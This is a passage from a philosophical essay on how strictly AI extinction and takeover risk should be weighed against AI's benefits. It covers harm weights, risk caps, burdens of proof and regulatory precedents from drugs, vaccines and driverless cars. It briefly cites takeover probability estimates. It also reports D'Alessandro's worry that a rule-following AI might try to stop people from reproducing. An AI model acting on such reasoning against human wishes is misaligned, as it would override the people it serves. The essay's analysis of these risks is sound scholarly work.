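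Averages also hide differences between people. Suppose success would let everyone live another 1,400 years. At a weight of 100, the limit is about 16% for a child with 70 years left and about 61% for someone with nine years left. If the weight is meant to protect each person from being killed, the child's limit seems the right one to use.

The limit also depends on whether the criterion counts years or lives. If we count lives, and treat success as saving everyone alive from an ordinary death, the limit is 1/(1 + w), so a weight of 100 gives about 1% instead of 25%. Centuries of extra life no longer offset the weight, because a saved life counts once however long it lasts. But then a cure that gave people five more years would count as much as one that gave them five hundred.

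A less crude solution is to put a ceiling on the benefits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes a version in which saving lives adds at most 100 points, however many people are saved, while killing an innocent person subtracts 1,000. Nobody may then do something certain to kill an innocent person, but someone may run up to a 10% risk of killing one if enough lives depend on it. The ceiling therefore caps the risk, although somebody still has to choose the point values. The cap is much stricter for extinction. If each of eight billion killings subtracts 1,000 points, no benefit could justify a risk above one in 80 billion. A ceiling can also lead people to reject an option that is better for every single person, which makes it hard to defend as a way of protecting them.

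### Where does a constraint give way?

Judgements about cases do little to narrow the choice of weight. If it is wrong to push a boulder onto one man to get two passengers to hospital, the weight must be at least two. In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, a paper about whether machines that follow deontological rules would be safe, D'Alessandro (2024) takes moderates to hold that reasons against harming are much stronger than reasons for benefiting, though not infinitely stronger. For example, it may be acceptable to kill one person to save a million, which would cap the weight at a million. In Bostrom's model, weights between two and a million correspond to limits between 94% and about one in 29,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses 1,000 only to illustrate a constraint that can give way.

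D'Alessandro distinguishes this view from threshold deontology, on which a constraint applies in full until enough is at stake, after which consequentialist reasoning takes over. A threshold set as a fixed number of lives works badly for AI. Suppose the constraint gives way once a million lives depend on breaking it. At 170,000 deaths a day, if AI could prevent all of them, a week's delay would exceed the threshold. The constraint would then never apply to advanced AI, and the dangers would be compared only by size, as the symmetry argument suggests. Moderates who want the asymmetry to matter need a ratio instead, requiring the benefit to be some number of times as large as the harm.

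Critics call any such number arbitrary and ask why a constraint should give way at 1,000 lives and not at 900. This objection is strongest against a sharp threshold, because one extra life turns a serious wrong into something permissible or even required. With a weight, the reasons for and against an act are nearly balanced just above and just below the cutoff, so its exact position matters less.

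Consequentialists also have to choose numbers that nobody can derive. In Jones's model with 10% growth, raising the assumed risk aversion from about 1 to 2 changes the acceptable chance of extinction much more than raising the harm weight from 1 to 10 does in Bostrom's. A somewhat arbitrary number can also be useful. Nobody can prove that adulthood begins at eighteen, but eight would clearly be too young. Still, a range from two to a million for the harm weight is far wider than the range of sensible ages for adulthood, and defenders of the asymmetry have done little to narrow it.

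### A weight that would forbid having children

One argument against very large weights concerns having children. Parents who have a child bring about all the pain in the child's life as well as all the pleasure. D'Alessandro points out that if causing pain is a way of harming, and harmful acts are wrong unless their benefits are far greater than their harms, then having children is wrong unless the good in a typical life is far greater than the bad. This follows even if most lives aren't terrible. If a typical life contained five times as much good as bad, any weight above five would imply that having children is wrong.

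D'Alessandro worries that a powerful AI system might accept this reasoning and try to stop people from reproducing. For a human regulator, this conclusion is more of a reason to recheck the criterion, because a rule that forbids births would cause the extinction it is meant to prevent.

Kamm's distinction between what people would have had anyway and what they have only with someone's help could avoid this problem. The weight would cover only losses of what people would have had anyway. A child who would not otherwise exist loses nothing that she would have had without her parents, so the weight would not apply to her. The same restriction is why the weight applied to the 40 years in Bostrom's model but not to the other 1,360. However, it also gives no extra protection to people whom AI might bring into a miserable future, since they too might not otherwise have existed.

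Even with the restriction, a large weight would condemn some things that most people accept. If ambulances killed one pedestrian for every fifty patients they saved, a weight of 100 would forbid them. Hansson's idea of a fair exchange of risks can explain why ambulances are acceptable, because the pedestrians they endanger may need one themselves. So a large weight is plausible only for risks outside such an exchange, and AI's risks may well be among them.

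### Proposed caps, from 2% to one in a billion

Most of the numbers proposed for AI are limits on the risk itself. An early one is the Faust parameter of 2%, which Häggström treats as the risk to accept in exchange for continuing with AI at all. Aaronson originally described a narrower trade in *Should GPT exist?* in February 2023, writing that he might accept a risk that high so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. That trade is harder to reconcile with the asymmetry, because a 2% risk amounts to 160 million expected deaths, and the quantum theory of gravity, one of the answers Aaronson hoped for, wouldn't by itself save anyone's life.

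Some readers mistook the 2% for a forecast. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson replied that he had never made one, then estimated the chance that the race to build generative AI plays a central part in human extinction, also at about 2%. He put the chance that it plays a central part in saving humanity at about the same, or maybe higher, and favoured proceeding "with extreme caution". On those figures the decision is close even if all deaths count equally. With a harm weight of three, the chance of rescue would have to be above 6% to justify proceeding.

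More recent proposals are far stricter. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Growiec and Prettner calculate how much risk a planner who cared about everyone's welfare would accept. If the danger comes all at once when AI takes over, the limit is 0.28%. If AI brings a continuing danger that grows as people get richer, the planner would never accept it. These results don't depend on a special objection to imposing harm, yet 0.28% is less than a tenth of what a weight of 1,000 allows in Bostrom's model.

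In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), the computer scientist Stuart Russell suggests that if a one-in-ten-million yearly chance of a nuclear meltdown is acceptable, an acceptable chance of extinction would be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concludes that current AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. If the risk is near 10%, this is an understatement, because 10% is ten million times one in 100 million.

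Russell's limit is lenient when measured by expected deaths, though it sounds extreme. A one-in-ten-million yearly chance of a meltdown that would kill 10,000 people amounts to 0.001 expected deaths a year, while a one-in-100-million yearly chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80. Someone who cared only about expected deaths would therefore want a much lower limit for AI than Russell does, unless AI's benefits were correspondingly greater.

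Aaronson draws the opposite lesson from nuclear power. He thinks the activists who fought it, and who made it more expensive in the name of safety, forced the world to burn more fossil fuel and so helped cause the climate crisis. Whether or not he is right about the history, a cap that ignores benefits would not prevent such a mistake.

Companies have mostly avoided the argument by not setting a numerical limit on risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer's framework a score of zero on quantifying its risk tolerance, because the framework refers only to an undefined "severe harm". A limit that vague doesn't rule out anything the company might build.

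### Catastrophe on both sides

A fixed cap on risk gives absurd results when people already face a great danger. Suppose an asteroid has a 50% chance of ending humanity, only superintelligence could deflect it, and building superintelligence carries a 3% risk of the same outcome. A fixed cap of 1% would forbid building it and leave everyone exposed to the asteroid. Almost everyone would reject this, including the people the cap is meant to protect, so a defensible cap must allow exceptions.

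People disagree about whether the actual world is like this. *How reasonable is taking extinction risk*, an essay mostly against gambling with extinction, makes a possible exception where other extinction risks are serious enough. Aaronson thought existential catastrophe this century was much more likely than 2% even before he considered AI. But *Upper bounds on tolerable risk*, a post that uses safety limits from other industries to argue for very low ones in AI, denies that we face any looming threat "against which superintelligence is our only hope".

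The criterion should credit AI only with reducing risk that safer means could not remove. If treaties and better vaccines could remove half of an 8% existing risk, AI should get credit for at most the other half. An 8% risk spread evenly over a century also comes to only about 0.8% in the first ten years. If ten years of research would cut AI's own risk from 5% to 2%, waiting would add about 0.8 percentage points of existing risk but remove three points of AI risk, so an immediate launch would fail the criterion even with no harm weight. A yielding cap should therefore yield only when the existing danger is large, close, and hard to reduce by safer means. The asteroid meets all three conditions, but war and pandemics much less clearly meet the last one.

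### When nobody knows the numbers

So far the risk has been a single figure, but there is no agreed figure for AI. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of doom at 99.99%, while the AI pioneer Yann LeCun considers it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. They may be estimating different things, since some people use "doom" to mean extinction and others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control.

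Even a narrower disagreement about the risks can prevent a harm weight, w, from settling the choice. Suppose the imposed risk is between 0.1% and 10%, and the existing risk that AI would remove is between 0.5% and 3%. Building is better on every combination of estimates only if the lowest risk removed exceeds the highest imposed risk times the weight, which means 0.5 > 10w, or w < 0.05. Halting is better on every combination only if 3 < 0.1w, or w > 30. Any weight between 0.05 and 30 leaves the matter undecided, so neither someone who counts all deaths equally nor someone who counts imposed deaths twenty times could tell which course is better.

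Some theories of decision-making permit any option that is best under at least one reasonable set of probabilities. On these figures, they would permit either building or halting. That would fit the symmetry argument, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such theories may permit practically everything.

A burden of proof does produce an answer. It compares the highest estimate of the imposed risk, 10%, with the lowest estimate of the risk removed, 0.5%, so building fails by a factor of 20 even with a harm weight of one. The geometric means of the two ranges are an imposed risk of 1% and a removed risk of about 1.2%, which would make building slightly safer. On those middle estimates, the harm weight would have to be about 24 for building to fail by a factor of 20. The burden of proof therefore affects the result far more than the choice between a weight of two and a weight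 of three.

This kind of strictness has an advantage over a large weight because it shrinks as people learn more. If tests and better theory showed that the imposed risk was between 0.1% and 0.4%, building would pass at a weight of one, since 0.4% is below 0.5%. At a weight of three, developers would have to bring the highest estimate below about 0.17%. They would have a strong reason to do safety research and publish it.

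The drawback is that the result depends on which estimates count as credible. If Yampolskiy's counts, no project will ever pass. If only the companies' own figures count, the rule may still be strict. *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* reports that Anthropic's chief executive has put the chance of catastrophic harm at 25%. Paul Christiano, a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board, gives a similar figure over a much shorter period. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, reports that he sees perhaps a 20% chance of AI misalignment ending normal life within a year, through death, enslavement or collateral damage. Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% for the fastest possible development. A workable rule might use a panel of forecasters and discard the highest and lowest tenth of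 their answers, but whoever picked the panel would have a lot of power over the result.

A person who prepares for the worst would compare the highest estimate of each risk. Here those are 10% for building and 3% for the existing risk, so plain caution also favours halting. But if the existing risk might be as high as 15%, plain caution would favour building, while the burden of proof would still forbid it. Putting that burden only on building therefore needs a justification. The obvious candidate is the claim that imposing a danger is worse than leaving one in place. Another is that developers have an interest in low estimates.

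Supporters of AI can demand the same treatment for a halt. On most accounts of barrier removal, a government that bans AI does more than allow the resulting deaths, so perhaps it should have to use the highest estimate of those deaths and the lowest estimate of the danger it averts. If both sides bear the burden of proof, neither will meet it, and the question will stay unresolved. Defenders of a ban then have to rely on the case of the passer-by who blocks the mountain rescuer without counting lives. But the passer-by can see the boulder, so he has a stronger justification than a government that is unsure whether AI would endanger anyone.

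Koch, in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, describes a proposal by Russell that combines a burden of proof with a cap on risk. Before deploying a system, its developer would have to show that the risk of losing control was below a set threshold. Testing alone could never show that the risk is below one in 100 million, because 95% confidence would require about 300 million trials without a failure, and a trial that ends in extinction can't be repeated. In practice, the rule would ban deployment until engineers understood AI well enough to calculate its failure rate, as they try to do for reactors. Russell may think that is the right result. But companies might produce the required figure without that understanding, and even *Upper bounds on tolerable risk* opposes "regulation asking for fake low probabilities".

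### How acceptable risks add up

Even if everyone agrees on the estimates, a cap on the risk of each release also lets the total risk keep growing. If a 2% risk is acceptable for GPT-5, Häggström points out, then presumably it is also acceptable for GPT-6, for GPT-7 and for every rival's models. Catastrophe becomes more likely than not at the thirty-fifth such release, when the chance of survival falls to 49.3%. After a hundred releases, it is 13%. *How reasonable is taking extinction risk* compares this kind of policy to playing Russian roulette a hundred times for a million dollars a round. With one bullet in six chambers, the player has about a one-in-80-million chance of surviving all hundred rounds.

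The calculation assumes that the risks are independent, which they may not be. If the 2% mostly reflects a single doubt, such as whether current training methods can produce a treacherous system at all, a few harmless releases are evidence that the rest will be harmless too. But each new system is usually more capable than the last, so a good record with weak systems may be weak evidence about strong ones. Existing risks also add up, as Bostrom says of his heart patient, and a single launch that ended them might be safer than centuries without it. This argument supports one decisive launch, but not a long series of products that each add a risk and remove very little.

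Jackson and Smith (2006) discuss the same problem in a different setting. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, they ask how theories that forbid some acts whatever the consequences can handle acts that only might be of the forbidden kind. In their best-known case, two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and a marksman can stop each avalanche only by shooting the skier. Under such a theory, he may shoot a deliberate murderer but never an innocent person who has no idea what he is doing, and he can't tell which each skier is.

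Suppose a man's rule is to shoot only if the chance of killing an innocent person is below 10%, and each of two skiers has an independent 6% chance of being innocent. He may shoot either one, but not both, because the chance that at least one is innocent is 11.6%. If we answer that he should consider each shot separately, he may kill them with two bullets but not with a single bullet that passes through both, which is ridiculous. If releases are also judged separately, a company with a 2% cap could release two systems with independent risks of 1.5% on different days, but not together, because their combined risk is almost 3%.

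Aboodi, Borer and Enoch replied that the limit should apply to each potential victim separately. The marksman may then shoot both skiers, since neither faces more than a 6% chance of being killed while innocent. This works because the skiers are different people. With AI, the same eight billion people bear the risk of every release, so applying the limit to each person separately doesn't help. Michael Huemer, like Jackson and Smith, has pointed out that the problem returns whenever several risks fall on one person.

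A harm weight works much better. If each release's benefits exceed its weighted harm, the same is roughly true of all the releases together, so it makes no difference how a company divides them up. A minor release's own benefits must also justify its risk, so a developer couldn't cite the eventual cure for ageing each time it wanted to sell a slightly better chatbot. Suppose a new model would add one month to the average person's life and have no other benefit. Using the 40-year figure, the acceptable chance of extinction is about 0.2% at a weight of one and 0.02% at a weight of ten.

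People who prefer a cap can apply it to the total risk from all advanced AI. If humanity will accept no more than 2%, and there will be 35 equally risky releases, each may carry a risk of about 0.06%, or one in 1,700. But nobody knows how many releases there will be, and the first company to launch could use up the whole allowance. A company can try to estimate the risk of its own next system, but it can't know how much of the total its rivals will take, so the cap works only if someone with authority over all the companies divides it among them.

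## May public authorities hold imposed risks to a stricter standard?

Only governments have the power to divide a total allowance of AI risk among companies. They also owe their citizens protection, and almost everything that happens in a country depends in some way on its laws. Some legal scholars have therefore argued that the distinction between doing and allowing harm means little for a government, even if it matters for everyone else.

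### Can a government merely allow harm?

The best-known version of this argument concerns the death penalty. Sunstein and Vermeule (2006), in *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?*, begin with a study suggesting that each execution in the United States prevents about 18 murders. A committee of the US National Research Council concluded in 2012 that research of this kind tells us nothing useful about deterrence. But Sunstein and Vermeule ask readers to take the figure as given, because they are mainly interested in what would follow from it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

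1. A government must have some policy on murder. Suppose it can choose Package A, which includes prison and programmes to prevent reoffending, or Package B, which adds the death penalty.
2. Leaving Package A in place is just as much a choice as adopting Package B.
3. On the assumed figures, more innocent people die under Package A.
4. So a government that keeps Package A can't excuse the extra murders by calling them the result of an omission.

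They support the second step with examples from ordinary law. If a court refuses to stop a factory from polluting a neighbour's air, it has in effect given the factory a right to pollute. They also doubt that intentions can distinguish the two packages, since policies come from a long process involving voters, legislators, administrators and judges. They point out that most deontologists are moderates, and think that 18 lives for one may be enough to override the constraint.

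The same reasoning applies to AI. A government with no AI law has chosen a system in which companies may build dangerous machines, so it can't claim to have stayed out of the matter. A government that halts AI also can't blame disease alone for the deaths that result from the halt. Officials would have to compare the two dangers by size, in line with the symmetry argument.

Adam Hosein replies in *Doing, Allowing, and the State* that governments are always acting, but this does not mean they do all the harm they could have prevented. That inference confuses acting with doing harm. Although a state must pay for courts and inspectors to avoid jailing innocent people, it still does harm when it jails an innocent person, and only allows harm when it fails to prevent a burglary.

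The third step of the argument also shows only that fewer people would have died if the government had chosen differently, not that the government killed those who died. The same is true of a driver who lets five people drown because he would have to run over one person to reach them, and nobody thinks he has killed the five.

Governments influence who dies in many indirect ways, but so do banks, churches and individuals. In one of Hosein's examples, a higher cigarette tax causes some people to lose their jobs or move, which changes who crosses a murderer's path. Someone who accidentally trips a traveller at an airport has a similar effect if the traveller misses her flight and a stranger murders her while she waits for the next one. We hold the murderer responsible because he chose to kill. A government shares responsibility when it is involved more closely, as Sudan's was when it armed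 the Janjaweed militia for raids in Darfur.

### Does a duty to protect change the balance?

Sunstein and Vermeule's better argument rests on the special duties of governments. A state collects taxes and demands obedience in return for protection, so it owes people more help than a stranger does, who may owe them very little. Sunstein and Vermeule conclude that people the state fails to protect have as strong a complaint as people it harms.

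Hosein first answers with a case from the legal philosopher Michael Moore. A father in Oklahoma poisoned his son's Halloween sweets to collect on an insurance policy. Suppose the mother had no part in the poisoning but withheld an antidote because she had a policy of her own. Moore thinks the father is more blameworthy, although both parents had a special duty to the boy. The case is unlikely to persuade anyone who sees no difference between Smith and Jones in the bathtub cases.

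Hosein's second answer is that a duty to protect someone is a reason not to harm them as well as a reason to help them. A bodyguard who punches her client has failed at her job, just as she would have if she had let somebody else punch him. Hosein infers that the state's special duties don't change the relative weight of harming and failing to help, but this doesn't follow. Suppose the reason against harming a stranger has a strength of 3 and the reason to help one has a strength of 1. If a duty to protect adds 10 to both, the ratio falls from 3:1 to 13:11, and the asymmetry almost disappears.

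He also needs the principle that special duties hold only within limits set by other people's rights. Someone who promises a friend another person's iPod gains no reason to steal it, because they had no right to give it away. Similarly, a bodyguard's contract gives her no extra right to break a stranger's leg to save her client. If this is right, a government's duty to the sick does not entitle it to endanger other people for their sake, or to authorise companies to do so.

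Permissive AI policy is harder for states to excuse because they forbid people to protect themselves by force. Nobody may break into a data centre to destroy a system they believe will kill them. If someone ties a man's hands and an attacker then breaks his legs, whoever tied his hands shares responsibility. Hosein thinks states escape this charge because everyone is safer when a single authority enforces rights impartially, but that defence assumes the authority does enforce them. If a government protects an AI company from attack but does nothing to protect the people the company endangers, it has lost much of its justification for forbidding them to defend themselves.

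Sick people can make a similar complaint. Governments stop patients from fighting their own diseases when they forbid unapproved medicines, and they would do the same if they banned AI that could have found a cure. On most accounts of barrier removal, stopping patients in this way requires more justification than failing to fund research.

Even if Sunstein and Vermeule are right about governments, their conclusion may not matter much for AI regulation. They object to using the distinction between doing and allowing harm to excuse the state's own conduct, and leave open whether it is sound for individuals. A law that holds developers to a strict standard for imposed risk governs the developers' conduct. Criminal law already applies the distinction to individuals. It forbids a surgeon to kill one patient for organs that would save five, but it doesn't punish people who decline to donate a kidney.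 Few people think a legislature must prove that these rules minimise deaths before enacting them.

Sunstein and Vermeule could reply that legislators still choose the rules and are responsible for the resulting deaths. But then it is hard to see why legislators should forbid the surgeon's operation, if it could save lives overall without frightening people away from hospitals. *Killing in Good Conscience*, a reply to their article, similarly objects that their logic would justify other injustices by the state as well as executions. So the state has good reason to distinguish between permitting a company to endanger people and failing to cure them. People whom the company endangers can demand that the state enforce their rights against it, while a cancer patient has no one to enforce rights against unless somebody blocks their treatment.

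### Precaution on both sides

Officials who want to be strict about new dangers often appeal to the precautionary principle. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental damage. Cass Sunstein objects that such measures carry risks too. As Sunstein and Vermeule note, restricting the insecticide DDT can spread malaria, and ground-level ozone seems to have health benefits as well as harmful effects. If regulators must take precautions against every serious risk, they are forbidden both to regulate and not to regulate. Sunstein thinks people miss this because they notice vivid dangers, mind losses more than missed gains, and assume that nature is benign.

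The symmetry argument makes the same objection about AI. But only a very strong version of the precautionary principle leads to paralysis. A weaker version might require better evidence of danger, cover only more serious harms, or demand a milder response. For example, a rule that developers must test a system before release is far less likely to lead to deaths than a permanent ban. Ahteensuu (2007) also concludes in *Defending the Precautionary Principle Against Three Criticisms* that the charges of incoherence and harmful side effects are not reasons to abandon the principle altogether.

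History also gives some support to precaution. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes Daniel Steel's study of supposedly excessive precautions. Steel found that in many of these cases governments had not regulated at all, or had taken only minor steps such as requiring warning labels on products containing saccharin. Delays in responding to real dangers, by contrast, often led to serious and lasting harm. Steel attributes this pattern to powerful groups being better able to defend their short-term profits than scattered victims are to defend themselves against uncertain harms. This explanation fits AI companies well. But a halt to AI would be a much larger intervention than a warning label, so these cases are weak evidence that a halt would do little harm.

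Catriona McKinnon's argument about climate change has the same limitation. She compares a world where people spend money on precautions they didn't need with one where they take none and suffer a climate catastrophe. She argues that the second is so much more unjust that we should take the precautions. But a needless halt to AI might result in millions of deaths as well as financial losses. Anyone who adapts her argument to AI has to show that extinction would be worse than even those losses.

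### Hourdequin's defence of the distinction

Another way to avoid Sunstein's paralysis is to deny that the two kinds of risk matter equally. Hourdequin (2007), in *Doing, Allowing, and Precaution*, points out that many environmental policies already seem to treat them differently. Most people think it is worse to drive a species to extinction than to fail to save one that is dying out for other reasons, and worse to pollute the air with chemicals that trigger asthma attacks than to leave pollen in it. If the precautionary principle applies mainly to dangers that people introduce, it no longer forbids every option.

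Hourdequin gives several reasons for treating human-caused and natural risks differently. One is fairness. If a factory's pollution falls mainly on a poor neighbourhood, someone has treated the residents unfairly, but nobody treats a child unfairly when she inherits a risk of diabetes. Shipping toxic waste to poor countries might reduce the total harm and still be unfair. Another reason is that people are more responsible for what they do than for what they allow. She adds that human-caused environmental risks are usually easier to predict and control than natural ones, and that human-caused environmental changes are often more dangerous because they are fast and unfamiliar.

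Finally, Hourdequin thinks there is some value in the world as we find it. Officials who only compared risks would have to treat the whole world as something to manage, and might ask which climate would be best for people instead of trying to preserve the current one.

Some of these reasons apply to AI better than others. The fairness argument is strong, since a few companies impose the danger on everyone. Superintelligence would also be an extremely fast and unfamiliar change. But it would be hard to predict, although people can control the danger by not building it. The value of preserving the world as we find it gives us little reason to tolerate cancer, since hardly anyone wants to preserve that.

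The line between human and natural dangers is also a problem. People cause wars and may create the next pandemic, but halting AI would leave these dangers in place, just as it would leave old age. The asymmetry instead needs a line between a danger that a particular developer adds and dangers that exist without that developer. Hourdequin acknowledges that the deontological and indirect consequentialist defences of the distinction both have problems, and the line gets harder to draw as more of the world becomes human-made.

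### From doing and allowing to fairness

Stephen John has tried to bring these ideas into official risk analysis, which usually multiplies the size of each harm by its probability and compares the total with the benefits. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John argued in 2007 that governments have an institutional obligation not to harm the population, which overrides their weaker obligation to do good. On this view, a regulatory decision that leads to harm is worse than one that leads to a forgone benefit.

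Under this proposal, officials first separate especially bad outcomes, such as the deaths of children, from ordinary ones, such as ugly phone masts. They can justify this by appealing to consequences, since earlier regulators often dismissed dangers that turned out to be real, or to the duty not to do harm. They then keep the cost-benefit analysis but accept weaker evidence that a policy might cause an especially bad outcome.

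Officials can reasonably act on a risk before scientists would consider it proven. Scientists conventionally accept a finding only when there would be less than a 5% chance of such a strong result by luck alone. That convention keeps mistakes out of textbooks, but it is a bad way to decide whether to evacuate a building. If officials think there is a 30% chance that a system has a fatal flaw, they should give that 30% its full weight, even if scientists would call the flaw unproven. This treats imposed risks more strictly than forgone benefits only if officials accept weaker evidence of harm than of benefit, which amounts to a kind of burden of proof.

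It can be hard to say who has done the harm. If an agency approves a drug that saves thousands of people and kills a few, John's 2007 argument counts the deaths as the result of the government's decision. But the company made the drug, a doctor prescribed it, and the patient chose to take it, so the government may only have permitted its use.

John later abandoned the simple version. *In Defence of Bad Science and Irrational Policies* (John 2010) argues that no simple distinction between doing and allowing environmental damage is tenable, but that a theory of fairness between people can preserve what made the distinction attractive. John is sceptical of Hourdequin's arguments, because officials could include unequal risks in a cost-benefit analysis, and because responsible agents need the distinction in some contexts but perhaps not in all. His own account starts from institutions that already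 have a special responsibility to promote welfare, which can't dismiss a preventable death as something they merely allowed.

But such institutions must also be able to justify their decisions to each person they expose to risk. John builds on James Lenman's principle that anyone who imposes risks should be able to satisfy each person affected that they took reasonable precautions against harming them. A net benefit overall would not satisfy someone the agency had endangered without checking. When the science is uncertain, reasonable precautions may include acting before the evidence is conclusive. *The Politics of Certainty* (John 2019) develops this point by presenting the precautionary principle as a "social epistemic rule", a rule about which claims policymakers should act on.

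This seems a better basis for AI regulation than a blunt distinction between acts and omissions. A government could explain to someone at risk from AI what tests it required and why it found them sufficient. It would also owe a cancer patient an explanation of a halt, including what it had done to find a cure by other means. Neither explanation has to be a death count. However, people can disagree widely about what counts as "reasonable precautions", and a patient with a year to live may find no explanation satisfactory.

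Some safety law already demands more than cost-benefit analysis. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Act requires limits on toxic substances at work to protect employees as far as is feasible. In 1981 the Supreme Court held, in a case about cotton dust, that the agency setting such a limit need not show that the limit's benefits exceed its costs. *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?* (Keating 2018) quotes Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner, who complain that this approach fits neither deontology nor any theory of well-being. But its appeal is fairly easy to understand, because employers profit from work that exposes their workers to the dust.

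### Medicines and the cost of delay

A medicines regulator can approve a drug that turns out to be harmful or delay one that would have saved lives. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took, caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide. The United States avoided most of this harm because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept asking for more evidence. When a good drug is delayed, nobody can identify the particular people who died waiting for it.

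Economists have tried to estimate what patients lose when regulators delay or reject effective drugs. In 1992 Congress allowed the FDA to charge companies fees to fund faster reviews. Tomas Philipson and colleagues calculated in 2008 that the faster approvals saved up to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons took at most about 56,000. Clinical trials commonly give a useless drug a 2.5% chance of passing. Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat found that the chance should be roughly 25% for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal, because patients lose so much when a drug that works fails its trial.

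The FDA is generally strict about approving drugs, but it can approve drugs for serious diseases on early evidence, and it lets some dying patients take experimental ones. These exceptions fit the idea that people with little to lose need less protection. The distinction between doing and allowing harm doesn't easily explain the general strictness, because approving a drug leaves doctors and patients free to refuse it, while rejecting one blocks treatment for willing patients. A better explanation is that harm from an approved drug is more visible, and regulators are more likely to be blamed for it. A more respectable reason is that patients can't test drugs themselves and rely on the regulator to check them.

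*The Application Matters* (2026) applies a harm weight to the choice of a treatment, using Russian roulette as the example. A player can switch to a slightly safer gun. Switching has a 6 in 42 chance of saving him when the old gun would have killed him, and a 5 in 42 chance of killing him when he would have lived. Switching therefore lowers his risk of death. But if saving a life counts as +1 and causing a death as −2, switching scores (6 − 10)/42, which is negative, so under this rule he should keep the more dangerous gun.

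Those figures are for one gun with six chambers and another with seven, each holding one bullet, and they assume that the two outcomes are independent. If everybody whom the new gun would kill would also have died with the old one, switching would kill nobody extra and would easily pass. A clinical trial would show the same death rates in both cases, one in six with the old gun and one in seven with the new. So a harm weight can depend on how many of the people who died under a treatment would have lived without it, which no ordinary trial reveals.

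Regulators keep watching for a drug's side effects after approving it. *Pharmacovigilance and bioethics* argues that ordinary risk assessment is not enough for rare effects that appear after years of treatment, or for new gene and cell therapies, and that regulators should consider the precautionary principle in these cases. The same difficulty is more severe for AI, which has no track record at the level of capability that worries people most.

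### The RotaShield vaccine

In August 1998 the FDA licensed RotaShield, the first vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in young children. Within a year, doctors had reported cases of infants who, shortly after vaccination, developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another and blocks it. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended suspending the vaccine in July 1999, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October. Later estimates put the risk at around one case per 10,000 vaccinated infants.

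Vaccinating all four million babies born in the United States each year would have caused about 400 cases of intussusception, most of them treatable. Rotavirus was sending roughly 55,000 American children to hospital every year and killing between 20 and 60. Even if RotaShield had prevented only half of those hospital stays, it would have prevented nearly 70 for each case it caused.

The comparison was even more lopsided in poorer countries. Umesh Parashar and colleagues estimated in 2003 that rotavirus killed about 440,000 young children a year, almost all in the developing world. That was about one child in every 293 worldwide. Suppose a poor country with that worldwide death rate had vaccinated a million infants, every case of intussusception was fatal, and the vaccine prevented half of rotavirus deaths. The vaccine would have killed 100 children and saved about 1,700. The bioethicist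 Charles Weijer argued in 2000 for similar reasons that research on the vaccine should continue in developing countries. Others feared that poor countries would appear to be accepting a product that Americans had rejected as unsafe. RotaShield did not come into general use there, and two replacements reached the market only in the mid-2000s, after trials with more than 60,000 infants each.

The distinction between doing and allowing harm is a poor justification for this outcome. The vaccine endangered the same infants it protected, nobody could tell in advance who would suffer, and parents could have made the decision. The case closely resembles Ritov and Baron's imaginary flu vaccine, where refusing seemed a mistake. The visibility of the harm explains the outcome better. The bowel blockages were concentrated in the two weeks after the first dose, so each case raised suspicion of the vaccine,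 while a child's death from diarrhoea looked like thousands of others. A consequentialist might still have defended the American decision, since a scandal could have put parents off other vaccines, including measles. That argument was much weaker in countries where rotavirus killed many children.

### Driverless cars

In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, modelled when the United States should allow driverless cars. They compared allowing the cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Across hundreds of scenarios, allowing them at 10% almost always saved more lives, sometimes hundreds of thousands more over 30 years. Early cars would prevent some deaths immediately, and experience on the road could help engineers improve them.

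About 40,000 people a year die on American roads. If driverless cars that were 10% safer than human drivers did all the driving, about 36,000 would die, many of whom would have survived under human drivers. Even so, the cars would lower everyone's risk of dying in a crash. This is a reply to critics who might compare them with Kamm's ambulance, which saves more people than it runs over. The cars would raise someone's risk only if we treated a death caused by software as a different kind of harm from a death caused by a drunk driver. Most people also use the roads and gain from safer traffic, so the asymmetry is hardly a reason to wait for near-perfect cars.

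Regulators and the public still react more strongly to a machine's mistakes than to a person's. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, and fled. The robotaxi also hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because officials thought the company had misrepresented the crash, and its owner, General Motors, later stopped funding its robotaxis. The crash did not lead to calls for similar restrictions on human drivers.

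The best argument for leniency towards driverless cars is that regulators can reverse their decision. Crashes kill a few people at a time, and a regulator can take a fleet off the road within a day. Drug regulators can also withdraw a medicine, though often only after many people have taken it. An AI program that helps to read X-rays is like the cars in this respect, and demanding near-perfection from it would probably lead to more deaths. With a system that might kill everyone, regulators would have no chance to learn from the first disaster. That would be a reason for strictness even if doing harm were no worse than allowing it.

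### What AI laws and company frameworks weigh

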